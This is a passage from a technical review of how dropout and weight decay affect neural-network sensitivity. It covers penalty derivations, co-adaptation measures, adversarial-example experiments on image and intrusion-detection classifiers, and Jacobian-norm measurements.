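Helmbold and Long studied ReLU networks of any depth with one output and squared loss, using a dropout rate of 0.5 for both inputs and hidden units. They avoided approximations, which can mislead even in a one-layer network.

Helmbold and Long's first theorem extends the halving example to deep networks. If each input feature is multiplied by its own nonzero constant, the first layer's weights can undo the change, so the network has the same output under every mask. Dropout therefore adds no extra penalty for fitting the data when the inputs are small and the weights must be large, but weight decay does. In a two-layer example with one nonzero input, they proved that if the input is too short relative to the decay coefficient, the best solution under weight decay sets every weight to zero. They also trained small networks on ten random examples at five input scales, and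 the training error depended on the scale with weight decay but not with dropout.

Moving scale from one layer of a ReLU network to another doesn't change the network's function, so it doesn't change its sensitivity to inputs either. The dropout penalty also stays the same, so in this respect it tracks the function more closely than weight decay does.

Depth gives the best evidence that dropout responds to amplification. Helmbold and Long considered a network with equal weights everywhere, no biases, and an input of all ones. Take 16 inputs, 16 units in each hidden layer and weights of 1/8, so that each layer doubles the values it receives. The network outputs 2 to the power of its depth, and the length of its input gradient also doubles with each layer. If the target equals the output, their formula gives these penalties:

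| Layers | Output | Dropout penalty | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 363 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 874,000 | 36.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 76.3 |

The dropout penalty grows exponentially with depth, while the sum of squared weights grows linearly. Doubling the output of the twenty-layer network quadruples the dropout penalty but raises the sum of squares by only 7% if all the weights grow by the same factor. In a deep network, the weight decay penalty grows roughly logarithmically with amplification.

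Nearly all of the growth in the table comes from the size of the output. With weights of 1/16, which keep the output at 1, the dropout penalties are only 0.35, 0.83 and 2.4. The penalty also does not discourage large outputs that the data require. Helmbold and Long proved that multiplying every target by c multiplies the loss tolerated under dropout by c². The squared loss scales by the same factor, so the balance between fitting the data and avoiding the penalty does not change.

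Dropout noise can also build up in a network that does not amplify its input. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, analysed wide ReLU networks at the start of training, with random weights scaled so that the signal would keep its size without dropout. Each layer of dropout then multiplies the mean squared signal by 1/(1 − q). At a rate of 0.1, fifty layers multiply it by 194. In the equal-weight example, the noise mostly averages out over the 16 units because all the contributions have the same sign. With random signs, the signal partly cancels as well, so extra width does not reduce the noise relative to the signal. Part of dropout's response to depth therefore comes from its own accumulated noise.

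### The penalty layer by layer

For classifiers and language models, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derived an approximate penalty that shows which derivatives matter. Start with dropout on one hidden layer with activations hⱼ. Dropout changes each activation by a random amount δⱼ, which has a mean of zero and a variance of hⱼ² × q/(1 − q). To second order, the loss changes by

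gᵀδ + ½ δᵀAδ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer and A is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the masks removes the first term, because δ has a mean of zero. It also removes the off-diagonal entries of A, because the masks are independent. What remains is

penalty ≈ q/(2(1 − q)) × Σⱼ hⱼ² Aⱼⱼ

The next step separates A into two parts. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden layer, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, A equals JᵀHJ plus a term for the curvature of the network itself. Wei and colleagues dropped the extra term, partly because it can be negative. If Jⱼ is the column of J for unit j, the penalty becomes

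penalty ≈ q/(2(1 − q)) × Σⱼ hⱼ² × JⱼᵀHJⱼ

With dropout on several layers, there is one such sum for each layer and the penalties add, because masks in different layers are independent.

For cross-entropy loss, H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes, JⱼᵀHJⱼ is p(1 − p)dⱼ², where p is now the probability of one class and dⱼ is the derivative of the difference between the two logits with respect to hⱼ. The result has the same form as the linear penalty:

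penalty ≈ q/(2(1 − q)) × p(1 − p) × Σⱼ (hⱼdⱼ)²

The approximation was fairly accurate in the one network where Wei and colleagues checked it directly, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on the Penn Treebank text collection with a dropout rate of 0.5. Dropout raised the average training loss by 0.053, and the approximation accounted for all but 0.009 of that. The approximation can fail when a mask switches a gate. Helmbold and Long give an example with inputs of 1 and −1, two hidden units that each add the inputs together, and a target of 8. The full network outputs 0 and has a loss of 64. Masks that drop the −1 open the gates and bring the output closer to the target, so the average loss is 54 and the true penalty is −10, whereas the approximate penalty can never be negative.

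The derivatives in the formula are with respect to hidden units rather than the input, so the layers before those units affect the penalty only through the sizes of the activations. Dropout on the inputs comes closest to penalising sensitivity directly, because it adds a term that contains the input-output Jacobian, with each column weighted by the square of the input value. But a pixel with value zero adds nothing to that term, so the penalty does not discourage a network from being sensitive to the black background of a handwritten digit.

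The penalty also measures each coordinate's effect separately. Suppose the output depends on 10,000 inputs, each with a value of 1 and a slope of 0.01. The sum of squared effects is 1, the same as for a single input with a slope of 1. Changing every input by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the output by 10 with the 10,000 inputs, but only by 0.1 with the single input. Adversarial perturbations coordinate their changes across inputs in this way, while dropout masks each coordinate independently.

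All these quantities come from the training examples. A hidden unit that is inactive on every training example adds nothing to its own layer's penalty because its activation is zero, even if the output would rise steeply once the unit became active. Dropout in earlier layers may occasionally activate the unit, but this offers some protection only against the disturbances those masks produce.

The penalty also shrinks as predictions become more certain. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the same derivatives add about 25 times less to the penalty on a confident example. Under the approximation, a network can lower its penalty by becoming more sensitive. If p is 0.99, doubling all the logits doubles their derivatives and quadruples the squared term, but p(1 − p) falls to about 0.0001, so the penalty becomes about 24 times smaller. With real dropout, larger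 logits also increase the loss from any mask that reverses the prediction. But the pressure to reduce sensitivity still nearly vanishes on examples where no likely mask comes close to reversing the prediction.

This weighting seems to be essential to dropout's success in language modelling. Wei and colleagues replaced H with the identity matrix, which turns the penalty into a plain one on the squared Jacobian from each hidden layer, still weighted by the activations. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out Penn Treebank text, where lower is better. The best L2 penalty reached 112.0, the plain Jacobian penalty 108.8 after careful tuning, and the version with H 84.5. Making the output stable in every direction was hardly better than shrinking the weights. The larger gain came from focusing the penalty on words whose predicted probability was neither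 close to 0 nor close to 1.

### The separate effect of update noise

The penalty is an average over masks, but each training step normally uses one random mask per example. The resulting gradient noise could improve the network independently of the penalty. To test this, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over k masks before each update, a method they call Dropout_k. This divides the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by k without changing the average objective, so k should make little difference if only the penalty matters.

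It made a large difference for LSTMs on two small text collections, Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text:

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.2 | 144.1 |
| Best L2 penalty | 112.0 | 137.5 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per update | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Dropout, 8 masks | 83.8 | 95.9 |
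| Dropout, 1 mask | 73.8 | 91.0 |
| Approximate penalty, no dropout | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| Approximate penalty plus artificial noise | 73.0 | 84.6 |

On Penn Treebank, dropout with 32 masks accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement, and the extra noise from using a single mask accounts for the rest. Adding artificial noise to the eight-mask version lowered its perplexity to 74.5, close to that of ordinary dropout. Since the average objective had not changed, this is good evidence that the noise itself was responsible for the further improvement.

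The benefit of the noise disappeared with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, a Transformer-XL language model reached a perplexity of 23.4 with one mask and 23.1 with four, compared with 29.5 without regularisation. On a fifth of that data, one mask was slightly better than four (46.1 against 47.4). The penalty therefore seems more dependable than the noise. How the noise affects sensitivity is unclear. The size of the noise depends on the activations and on the derivatives of the loss with respect to them, so it may favour networks where these are small, but Wei and colleagues left a more precise account to future work.

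### Measuring co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues judged co-adaptation mainly by looking at pictures of learned features. Researchers who later tried to define it precisely reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

Helmbold and Long examined whether dropout can favour negative weights. They used two training examples, an input of all zeros with a target of 0 and an input of all ones with a target of 1. A plain average of the inputs fits both perfectly, so the data can be fitted without negative weights. But dropout on the inputs makes the average fluctuate with the number of inputs that survive. A network can remove this fluctuation with hidden units that have negative weights. Unit i has a weight of 1 from input i and −1 from every earlier input, so it is active only if input i survives and all the earlier ones are dropped. Exactly one unit is active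 whenever any input survives, so the total no longer depends on how many do.

Helmbold and Long proved that with more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, every network that minimises the dropout loss has at least one negative weight. They argue that this is a form of co-adaptation, since the weights jointly cancel noise that dropout itself created. In 1,000 simulations with five inputs, the network trained with dropout had more negative weights than its counterpart trained without it 584 times, and fewer 338 times.

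Their construction can also be more sensitive than the average it replaces. With 64 inputs, the plain average has an input gradient of length 1/8. Near the input of all ones, the construction's output depends on just one input at a time, with a gradient of length 1/2. The length is 1/2 rather than 1 because the dropout loss is lowest when the full network outputs about half the target, which compensates for the doubling of surviving inputs. In a wide enough network, the construction has the lower dropout loss even though its gradient is four times as long. Training may not find this solution, but the example shows that lowering the dropout loss can raise sensitivity.

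Arora and colleagues disputed the conclusion about co-adaptation and proposed a different measure. They define a unit's flow as its root-mean-square activation times the size of its outgoing weight, and they call a network co-adapted if a few units carry most of the flow. If ψ is the list of flows for n units, their measure is

φ = (sum of the flows) / (√n × length of ψ)

φ is 1 when all n units have the same flow and 1/√n when a single unit carries all the flow, so for 100 units it ranges from 0.1 to 1. In a two-layer network under squared loss, the dropout penalty is q/(1 − q) times the sum of the squared flows. For a given total flow, this sum is smallest when the flows are equal, so dropout should push φ towards 1.

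Arora and colleagues tested this prediction on two-layer networks that distinguished handwritten 4s from 7s in MNIST, with dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and 50 runs per setting. Higher dropout rates raised φ, meaning less co-adaptation by this definition, and narrowed the gap between training and test error. Training without dropout also tended to spread the flow. Dropout had less effect in wider networks, as expected from a penalty that shrinks when many units share the output.

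These results are consistent with those of Helmbold and Long because φ ignores signs. Two units that contribute 10 and −9 have a φ of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, although each depends on the other to cancel its error, which is close to what Hinton and colleagues originally meant by co-adaptation. A high φ is also weak evidence about sensitivity, since a network made of identical copies has a φ of 1 however steep its function is.

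Mori and Mignacco (2025) give a measure more clearly linked to sensitivity in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*. They trained a network with two hidden units to imitate a single unit from noisy labels, using a new example at every step. They split each hidden unit's weights into a part that matched the target unit and a perpendicular part that came from noise. Without dropout, the two units learned similar noise because they trained on the same examples. With a dropout rate of 0.32, the noise parts were much less correlated and the test error was substantially lower, even though each unit matched the target less closely.

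When the two noise parts have less in common, the network can be less sensitive to input changes that are irrelevant to the task, because in this network the sum of the two parts largely determines that sensitivity. If each part has length 1, their sum has length 2 when they are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

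## Adversarial examples in networks trained with weight decay or dropout

Researchers test worst-case sensitivity directly with adversarial perturbations, either by searching for the smallest change to the input that causes an error or by fixing the size of the change and counting the errors. If weight decay or dropout made a classifier less sensitive in its worst direction, an attacker would usually need a larger change to cause an error. Tests of dropout have found little or no protection. The results for weight decay are mixed, and seem to depend on the network, the strength of the decay and the size of the change.

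### The smallest change that causes an error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the shortest change that makes a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, they minimised a weighted sum of the length of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the label only just switched. The lengths they report may therefore be longer than the true minimum.

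They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a distortion of 0.062 is about 16 grey levels out of 255. The table gives the average distortion that reduced each classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero:

| Classifier | Decay coefficient | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
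| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on autoencoder features | 0.000001 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Raising the weight decay coefficient 10,000-fold only slightly more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifiers, and it nearly tripled their test error. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions, so the gain in robustness must have come from a change in the relative sizes of the weights, not from their overall shrinkage.

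The network with two hidden layers of 100 units was much more accurate than any of the linear classifiers and slightly easier to fool. This is good evidence that a network can have weight decay and low test error and still be very sensitive. It is weaker evidence about what decay does in a deeper network, because the decay coefficients were tiny and the table has no matching network with stronger decay or no decay. The type of network seems to matter too, since the classifier in the last row had one of the smallest coefficients but took more distortion to fool than either network with two hidden layers.

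Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes did. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the distortion in the table, caused errors on only 5% of training images for the 100-unit network and 4.3% for the 200-unit one. A test with random noise could therefore make both networks look robust.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product, excluding normalisation layers, is about 793,000. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound rules them out.

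If the top two logits differ by 10, a bound of 793,000 guarantees the decision only against input changes shorter than about 0.000009. The adversarial changes that the team found for AlexNet were hard to see but much larger, with an average distortion of 0.0065, so the bound does not rule them out.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of many inputs. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. For a linear output with weights w, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign and shifts the output by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the output moves by 19.6. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, it typically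 moves by only 0.7.

The usual L2 penalty does not control this worst case. Like the dropout penalty, it sums squares, so it can be the same for many small weights as for a single large one. L1 weight decay, which penalizes ‖w‖₁, matches the attack more closely.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the attack to networks by replacing the sign of the weights with the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step and is exact for a two-class linear classifier. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it raised the error of a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

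Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout networks with dropout and concluded that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. The networks were still very vulnerable, but they did not report the same attack on a matching network without dropout, so it is unclear whether dropout helped a little.

Two of their other experiments suggest why dropout would not help much. A maxout network trained on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, and one trained with noise drawn evenly from between −0.25 and 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. Independent noise with a mean of zero rarely lines up with the direction that most increases the network's error, and dropout on the input is noise of this kind. People also often describe dropout as a way of averaging many networks, and an explicit average of twelve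 maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool it.

Training on attacked images worked much better. This method, called adversarial training, computes new perturbations against the current network at every step. It reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### L1 decay and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, to explain why L1 decay is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the margin be M = y(w·x + b), and let ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z). The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and the ordinary loss on an example is ζ(−M). The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the two methods minimise the averages of

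adversarial training: ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − M)

L1 weight decay: ζ(−M) + λ‖w‖₁

In adversarial training, the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the margin is large enough to withstand the attack. The derivative of the L1 decay penalty with respect to ‖w‖₁ is always λ. The derivative of the adversarial loss is ε/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin that remains after the attack. With ε = 0.25, this is 0.125 at m = 0 (the decision boundary), 0.0025 at m = 4.6, and about 0.00001 at m = 10. Weight decay therefore keeps shrinking the weights even when the margin is already large enough.

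With more than two classes, L1 decay also overestimates what an attacker can do, because it penalises the weights of every class as if one perturbation could exploit them all at once, which is usually impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the overestimate is even larger in a deep network.

Their experiment with maxout networks on MNIST fits this argument. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. L1 decay on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve its test error.

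Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) criticised this comparison in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* because it relied on one reported result, for a network of unreported size and depth. They also argued that the penalty in adversarial training fades only if the model can classify the attacked examples confidently and correctly, which a large ε can prevent. The penalty did not disappear in their own logistic regression experiments with ε = 0.25. Another weakness is that Goodfellow and colleagues reported training error for L1 decay, not error under attack. Their experiment therefore shows that strong L1 decay can block learning, but not how robust a successfully trained network would be.

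### Where weight decay has helped

Galloway and colleagues argued that weight decay can improve a linear classifier by changing which examples determine its boundary. In logistic regression, the contribution of an example with margin M to the weight update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^M). When the weights are large, most correctly classified examples have large margins and contribute very little, so the few difficult examples determine the boundary. Strong decay keeps the margins small, so the scaling factor is about one half for every example. The weights are then close to the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and they rely less on pixels that barely differ between the two digits.

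Galloway and colleagues repeated the test on 3s and 7s with a classifier that started from this difference and trained with L2 decay. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 caused 59% errors, compared with 99% in the 2014 experiment, while error on clean images rose from 1.6% to about 4%. Most of the benefit was present before training. However, decay can evidently produce a similar solution by itself, since strong L2 decay from a random start gave 64% errors under attack and strong L1 decay gave 43%, both with about 4% error on clean images.

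The classifier with L2 decay also held up reasonably well against attacks that changed only a few pixels but could change each by any amount. The adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of only 29% under the fast gradient sign method, but setting about twenty pixels to full brightness made it fail. Galloway and colleagues took this as evidence that weight decay protects against a wider range of attacks, though less strongly.

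L2 decay gave a smaller benefit in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network was trained with and without decay, then attacked with projected gradient descent, a method that takes many small gradient steps. For changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255, the network with decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. For larger changes the network without decay did better, but by then accuracy was only about 15%.

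The strongest results in favour of weight decay come from Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 56 pixels across and trained networks with two hidden layers, some with batch normalisation on one of them. They then used an attack of 100 steps that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 standard deviations of the pixel values:

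| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| No | Yes | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Yes | No | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Without batch normalisation, weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. This is evidence against the claim that weight decay has no effect on worst-case sensitivity. The gain under attack was even larger with batch normalisation, although the normalised layer's output hardly depends on the size of the weights just before it. Only one hidden layer was normalised, so weight decay could still act through the others.

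The size of the image explains part of the effect. A linear classifier without weight decay was 53.9% accurate under a one-step attack of the same size on the original digits, but only about 18% accurate on the 56-pixel versions. The larger images contain no new information, but they give the attacker four times as many pixels to change. With decay coefficients chosen separately for each image size, accuracy under attack stayed between about 52% and 54%, even on images 112 pixels across. (On those largest images, decay cost about half a percentage point of accuracy on clean digits.)

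These were small networks and simple images, and the changes were much smaller than those in the 2014 experiments. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a review of the field, Goodfellow (2018) accepted that large enough weight decay eventually makes a model robust, but said that it also makes accuracy on clean data relatively poor. Goodfellow added that this depends on the problem, and in the MNIST table above the loss of accuracy was small. He found no apparent benefit from dropout against adversarial examples.

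### Where stronger decay made networks easier to fool

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite effect in larger convolutional networks. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at several decay strengths and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Against changes of 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255, every network had an accuracy of essentially zero, whatever the decay. They therefore compared the networks at a single grey level:

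| Network | No decay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 28.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |

The strongest weight decay that Liang and Huang tested reduced accuracy under attack by 4 to 12 percentage points in all four networks, while it raised accuracy on clean images by 1 to 2 points. When they penalised other norms of the layers, the strongest setting again reduced robustness in every network. They describe the harm from penalising norms as slight, which is fair only for the weaker settings, where the results were mixed and some of the differences may be chance.

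Batch normalisation may explain part of the disagreement with Galloway and colleagues. ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX normally use it throughout, so decay can act through only a few layers. The small CIFAR-10 network that benefited from decay had no batch normalisation. The strength of the decay probably matters too. In the logistic regression tests, decay was strong enough to make the classifier fit the clean data worse, whereas Liang and Huang's networks became more accurate on clean images. The two groups also used different attacks, and no experiment here varies these factors separately.

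Liang and Huang then made networks robust in another way, using three kinds of adversarial training on each of the four architectures, and compared their layer norms with those of ordinary networks. The robust networks' norms were about as large or larger, and the difference was especially clear for ResNet-18 and SENet-18. Small layer norms are evidently not necessary for robustness. However, layer norms are a poor measure of sensitivity in networks with batch normalisation.

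Liang and Huang also gave two theoretical reasons why large norms need not be harmful. First, the layers may cancel each other out, as they partly do in the small two-layer network earlier. In the extreme case, every layer can have an arbitrarily large norm while the output is always zero. Second, a large Lipschitz constant may come from a region that contains no data, whereas an attack on an image depends on how the network behaves close to that image. They proved that if the classes are far enough apart, some network classifies every attacked example correctly and still has an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

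Liang and Huang offer a tentative explanation, which they did not test directly, for the harm from strong penalties. A network that is flat around its training examples may need to change steeply between classes, which can require large weights. If a penalty rules those out, the network may have to spread the change over a wider region, including the neighbourhoods of the examples.

### Recent tests

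Later evidence linking weight decay to robustness is suggestive but mostly indirect. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies local complexity, which roughly measures how finely a ReLU network divides the space around the data into regions where the network is linear. In a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on part of MNIST, local complexity fell late in training, and it fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Robustness to adversarial examples also improved late in training. These results connect weight decay to robustness only through local complexity, so they do not show that stronger decay made the network more robust.

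Adjusting the weight decay coefficient during training may work better than fixing it in advance. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), a 2023 method that sets the coefficient from the gradients of the classification loss and the regularisation term significantly improved adversarial robustness.

The most recent test of dropout used classifiers that detect malicious network traffic rather than image classifiers. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft from May, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) compared about 2,200 configurations that varied in dropout, activation function, number of hidden layers (one to five) and number of input features (12 to 123). They used three gradient-based attacks and measured the success rate, the share of adversarial examples that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

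Attacks succeeded more often on deeper networks and generally on those with more than 30 input features. Networks with ReLU units resisted attacks better than networks with either of two smoother activation functions. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to the ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs, which hides useful gradients from the attacker. If so, the ReLU networks might be less robust than they appear against attacks that do not rely on gradients.

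A dropout rate of 0.5 made little difference. The attacks' success rate fell slightly in some configurations, including the five-layer network, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. If those intervals include the variation between attacks and perturbation sizes, as they do in the paper's comparison of activation functions, dropout could have a small but consistent benefit despite the overlap.

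## Jacobian norms measured with and without each regulariser

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how steep the network is and how far the example is from a decision boundary. Several groups have measured steepness separately by computing the input-output Jacobian after training. Their results are the strongest evidence that weight decay lowers average sensitivity, but they disagree on whether dropout raises or lowers it.

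Most of these studies use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F. If every input value receives independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the noise Δx changes the output by about JΔx, and

average of ‖JΔx‖² = σ² × (sum of the squared entries of J) = σ²‖J‖_F²

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) treats the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian as a measure of average sensitivity because small random noise with standard deviation σ in each input coordinate typically moves the output by about σ times the norm. If σ is 0.01, the output moves by about 0.33 when the norm is 32.9 and by about 0.046 when it is 4.6.

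### One regulariser at a time

Those two norms come from Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with an L2 penalty (coefficient 0.0005), with dropout (rate 0.5 in two of the fully connected layers) or with neither. They also tried penalising ‖J‖_F² directly, with a coefficient of 0.01, and repeated the experiment with a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over five runs, with the norms measured on test images:

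| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| L2 penalty | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The L2 penalty reduced the Jacobian norm by a factor of 7.2 on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose slightly on both. These are large effects for a penalty that does not include the Jacobian. The larger reduction on MNIST may be due mostly to the learning rate rather than the images, because the rate was ten times higher on MNIST and so the same coefficient shrank the weights ten times as fast.

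Weight decay must also have reduced the largest local stretch near a typical image, which is the spectral norm of the Jacobian. A classifier with ten logits has a Jacobian with at most ten nonzero singular values, so the spectral norm is at least ‖J‖_F/√10 and at most ‖J‖_F. On MNIST, it therefore averaged at least 10.4 without a regulariser and at most 4.6 with the L2 penalty. On CIFAR-10, it averaged at least 36.4 without a regulariser and at most 29.4 with the penalty. These bounds do not cover the steepest points in the input space, which determine the Lipschitz constant.

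Dropout lowered the norm by about a third on MNIST and raised it by 60% on CIFAR-10. Hoffman and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods as more or less the same on the two datasets, which overlooks this reversal. The CIFAR-10 network with dropout was the most accurate and the most sensitive in the table. Two properties of the approximate dropout penalty might explain the network's sensitivity, though nobody has tested either explanation here. The penalty affects the convolutional layers, which come before the dropout, only through the sizes of their activations, and larger logits can lower the penalty on confident examples.

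The direct penalty reduced the norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Hoffman and colleagues chose its coefficient for accuracy and resistance to noise but used standard values for the L2 penalty and dropout. Computing the norm exactly for ten classes would need ten backward passes, one for each logit. Instead, they drew a random unit vector v in the space of logits and used one pass to differentiate v·z with respect to the input, where z is the vector of logits. Each component of v has an average square of 1/10, so ten times the squared length of this gradient averages to ‖J‖_F². Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual.

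Networks with lower Jacobian norms weren't always more accurate on unfamiliar data. Hoffman and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4% with no regulariser, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout and 83.3% with the L2 penalty, although the L2 network's norm was four times that of the Jacobian-penalty network.

### The effect of the optimiser

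Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured the effect of weight decay in two larger image classifiers. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of examples, with K-FAC, a second-order optimiser that rescales each step using an estimate of the curvature. This part of their analysis concerns networks without batch normalisation. (With it, they found that decay under SGD acts mainly by raising the effective learning rate.) They report the squared norm, so the last column takes the square root of each ratio:

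| Network | Optimiser | Squared norm, no decay | Squared norm, decay | Reduction in the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SGD | 564 | 142 | 2.0 times |
| ResNet32 | SGD | 2,765 | 1,074 | 1.6 times |
| VGG16 | K-FAC | 498 | 51.4 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 2,115 | 64.2 | 5.7 times |

The squared Jacobian norm of ResNet32 under K-FAC fell by a factor of 33, so the norm itself fell by a factor of 5.7. Although 33 is larger than the reduction Hoffman and colleagues achieved by penalising the Jacobian directly, the figure to compare with theirs is 5.7.

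Under SGD, weight decay had a much smaller effect here than in Hoffman and colleagues' networks. The reason isn't clear, because the networks, training schedules and choice of decay coefficient all differ. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and decay coefficient for each optimiser by accuracy on held-out images, so part of the gap between SGD and K-FAC could come from different amounts of decay.

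They also explain that gap theoretically. Let C be K-FAC's curvature matrix. The optimiser multiplies the training gradient by C⁻¹ but shrinks the weights in a separate term, as AdamW does. Suppose we instead add a penalty of (β/2)θᵀCθ to the loss, where θ is the vector of weights and β sets the penalty's strength. If we treat C as fixed, the penalty's gradient is βCθ, and multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives βθ, which is the weight decay term. Weight decay under K-FAC therefore acts approximately like a penalty on θᵀCθ, whereas under SGD it is a penalty on θᵀθ, the sum of squared weights.

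The next step is to work out what θᵀCθ measures. In the version of K-FAC in the table, C approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of J_θᵀJ_θ over the training examples, where J_θ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Take a linear network with n weight matrices and no biases. Raising all the weights in one layer by 1% raises the output f by 1%, so the derivatives for that layer, multiplied by its weights, add up to f. K-FAC treats the layers separately, and each one contributes the average of ‖f‖² to θᵀCθ. Since f = Jx, the noise formula above applies again if the inputs have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. The result is

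θᵀCθ = n × (average of ‖f‖²) = n‖J‖_F²

In this idealised case, weight decay that uses θᵀCθ as its penalty penalises the Jacobian. In a deep chain of single weights, this penalty grows much faster with the gain than the ordinary one does. With fifty layers, raising the gain from 1 to 1000 increases the smallest possible sum of squared weights from 50 to 65.9, but increases θᵀCθ from 50 to 50 million.

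Real classifiers are nonlinear and have correlated inputs. K-FAC also normally adds a multiple of the identity matrix to C for stability, which brings back some of the ordinary penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relationship still holds by training fully connected networks on MNIST and VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, θᵀCθ correlated strongly with ‖J‖_F².

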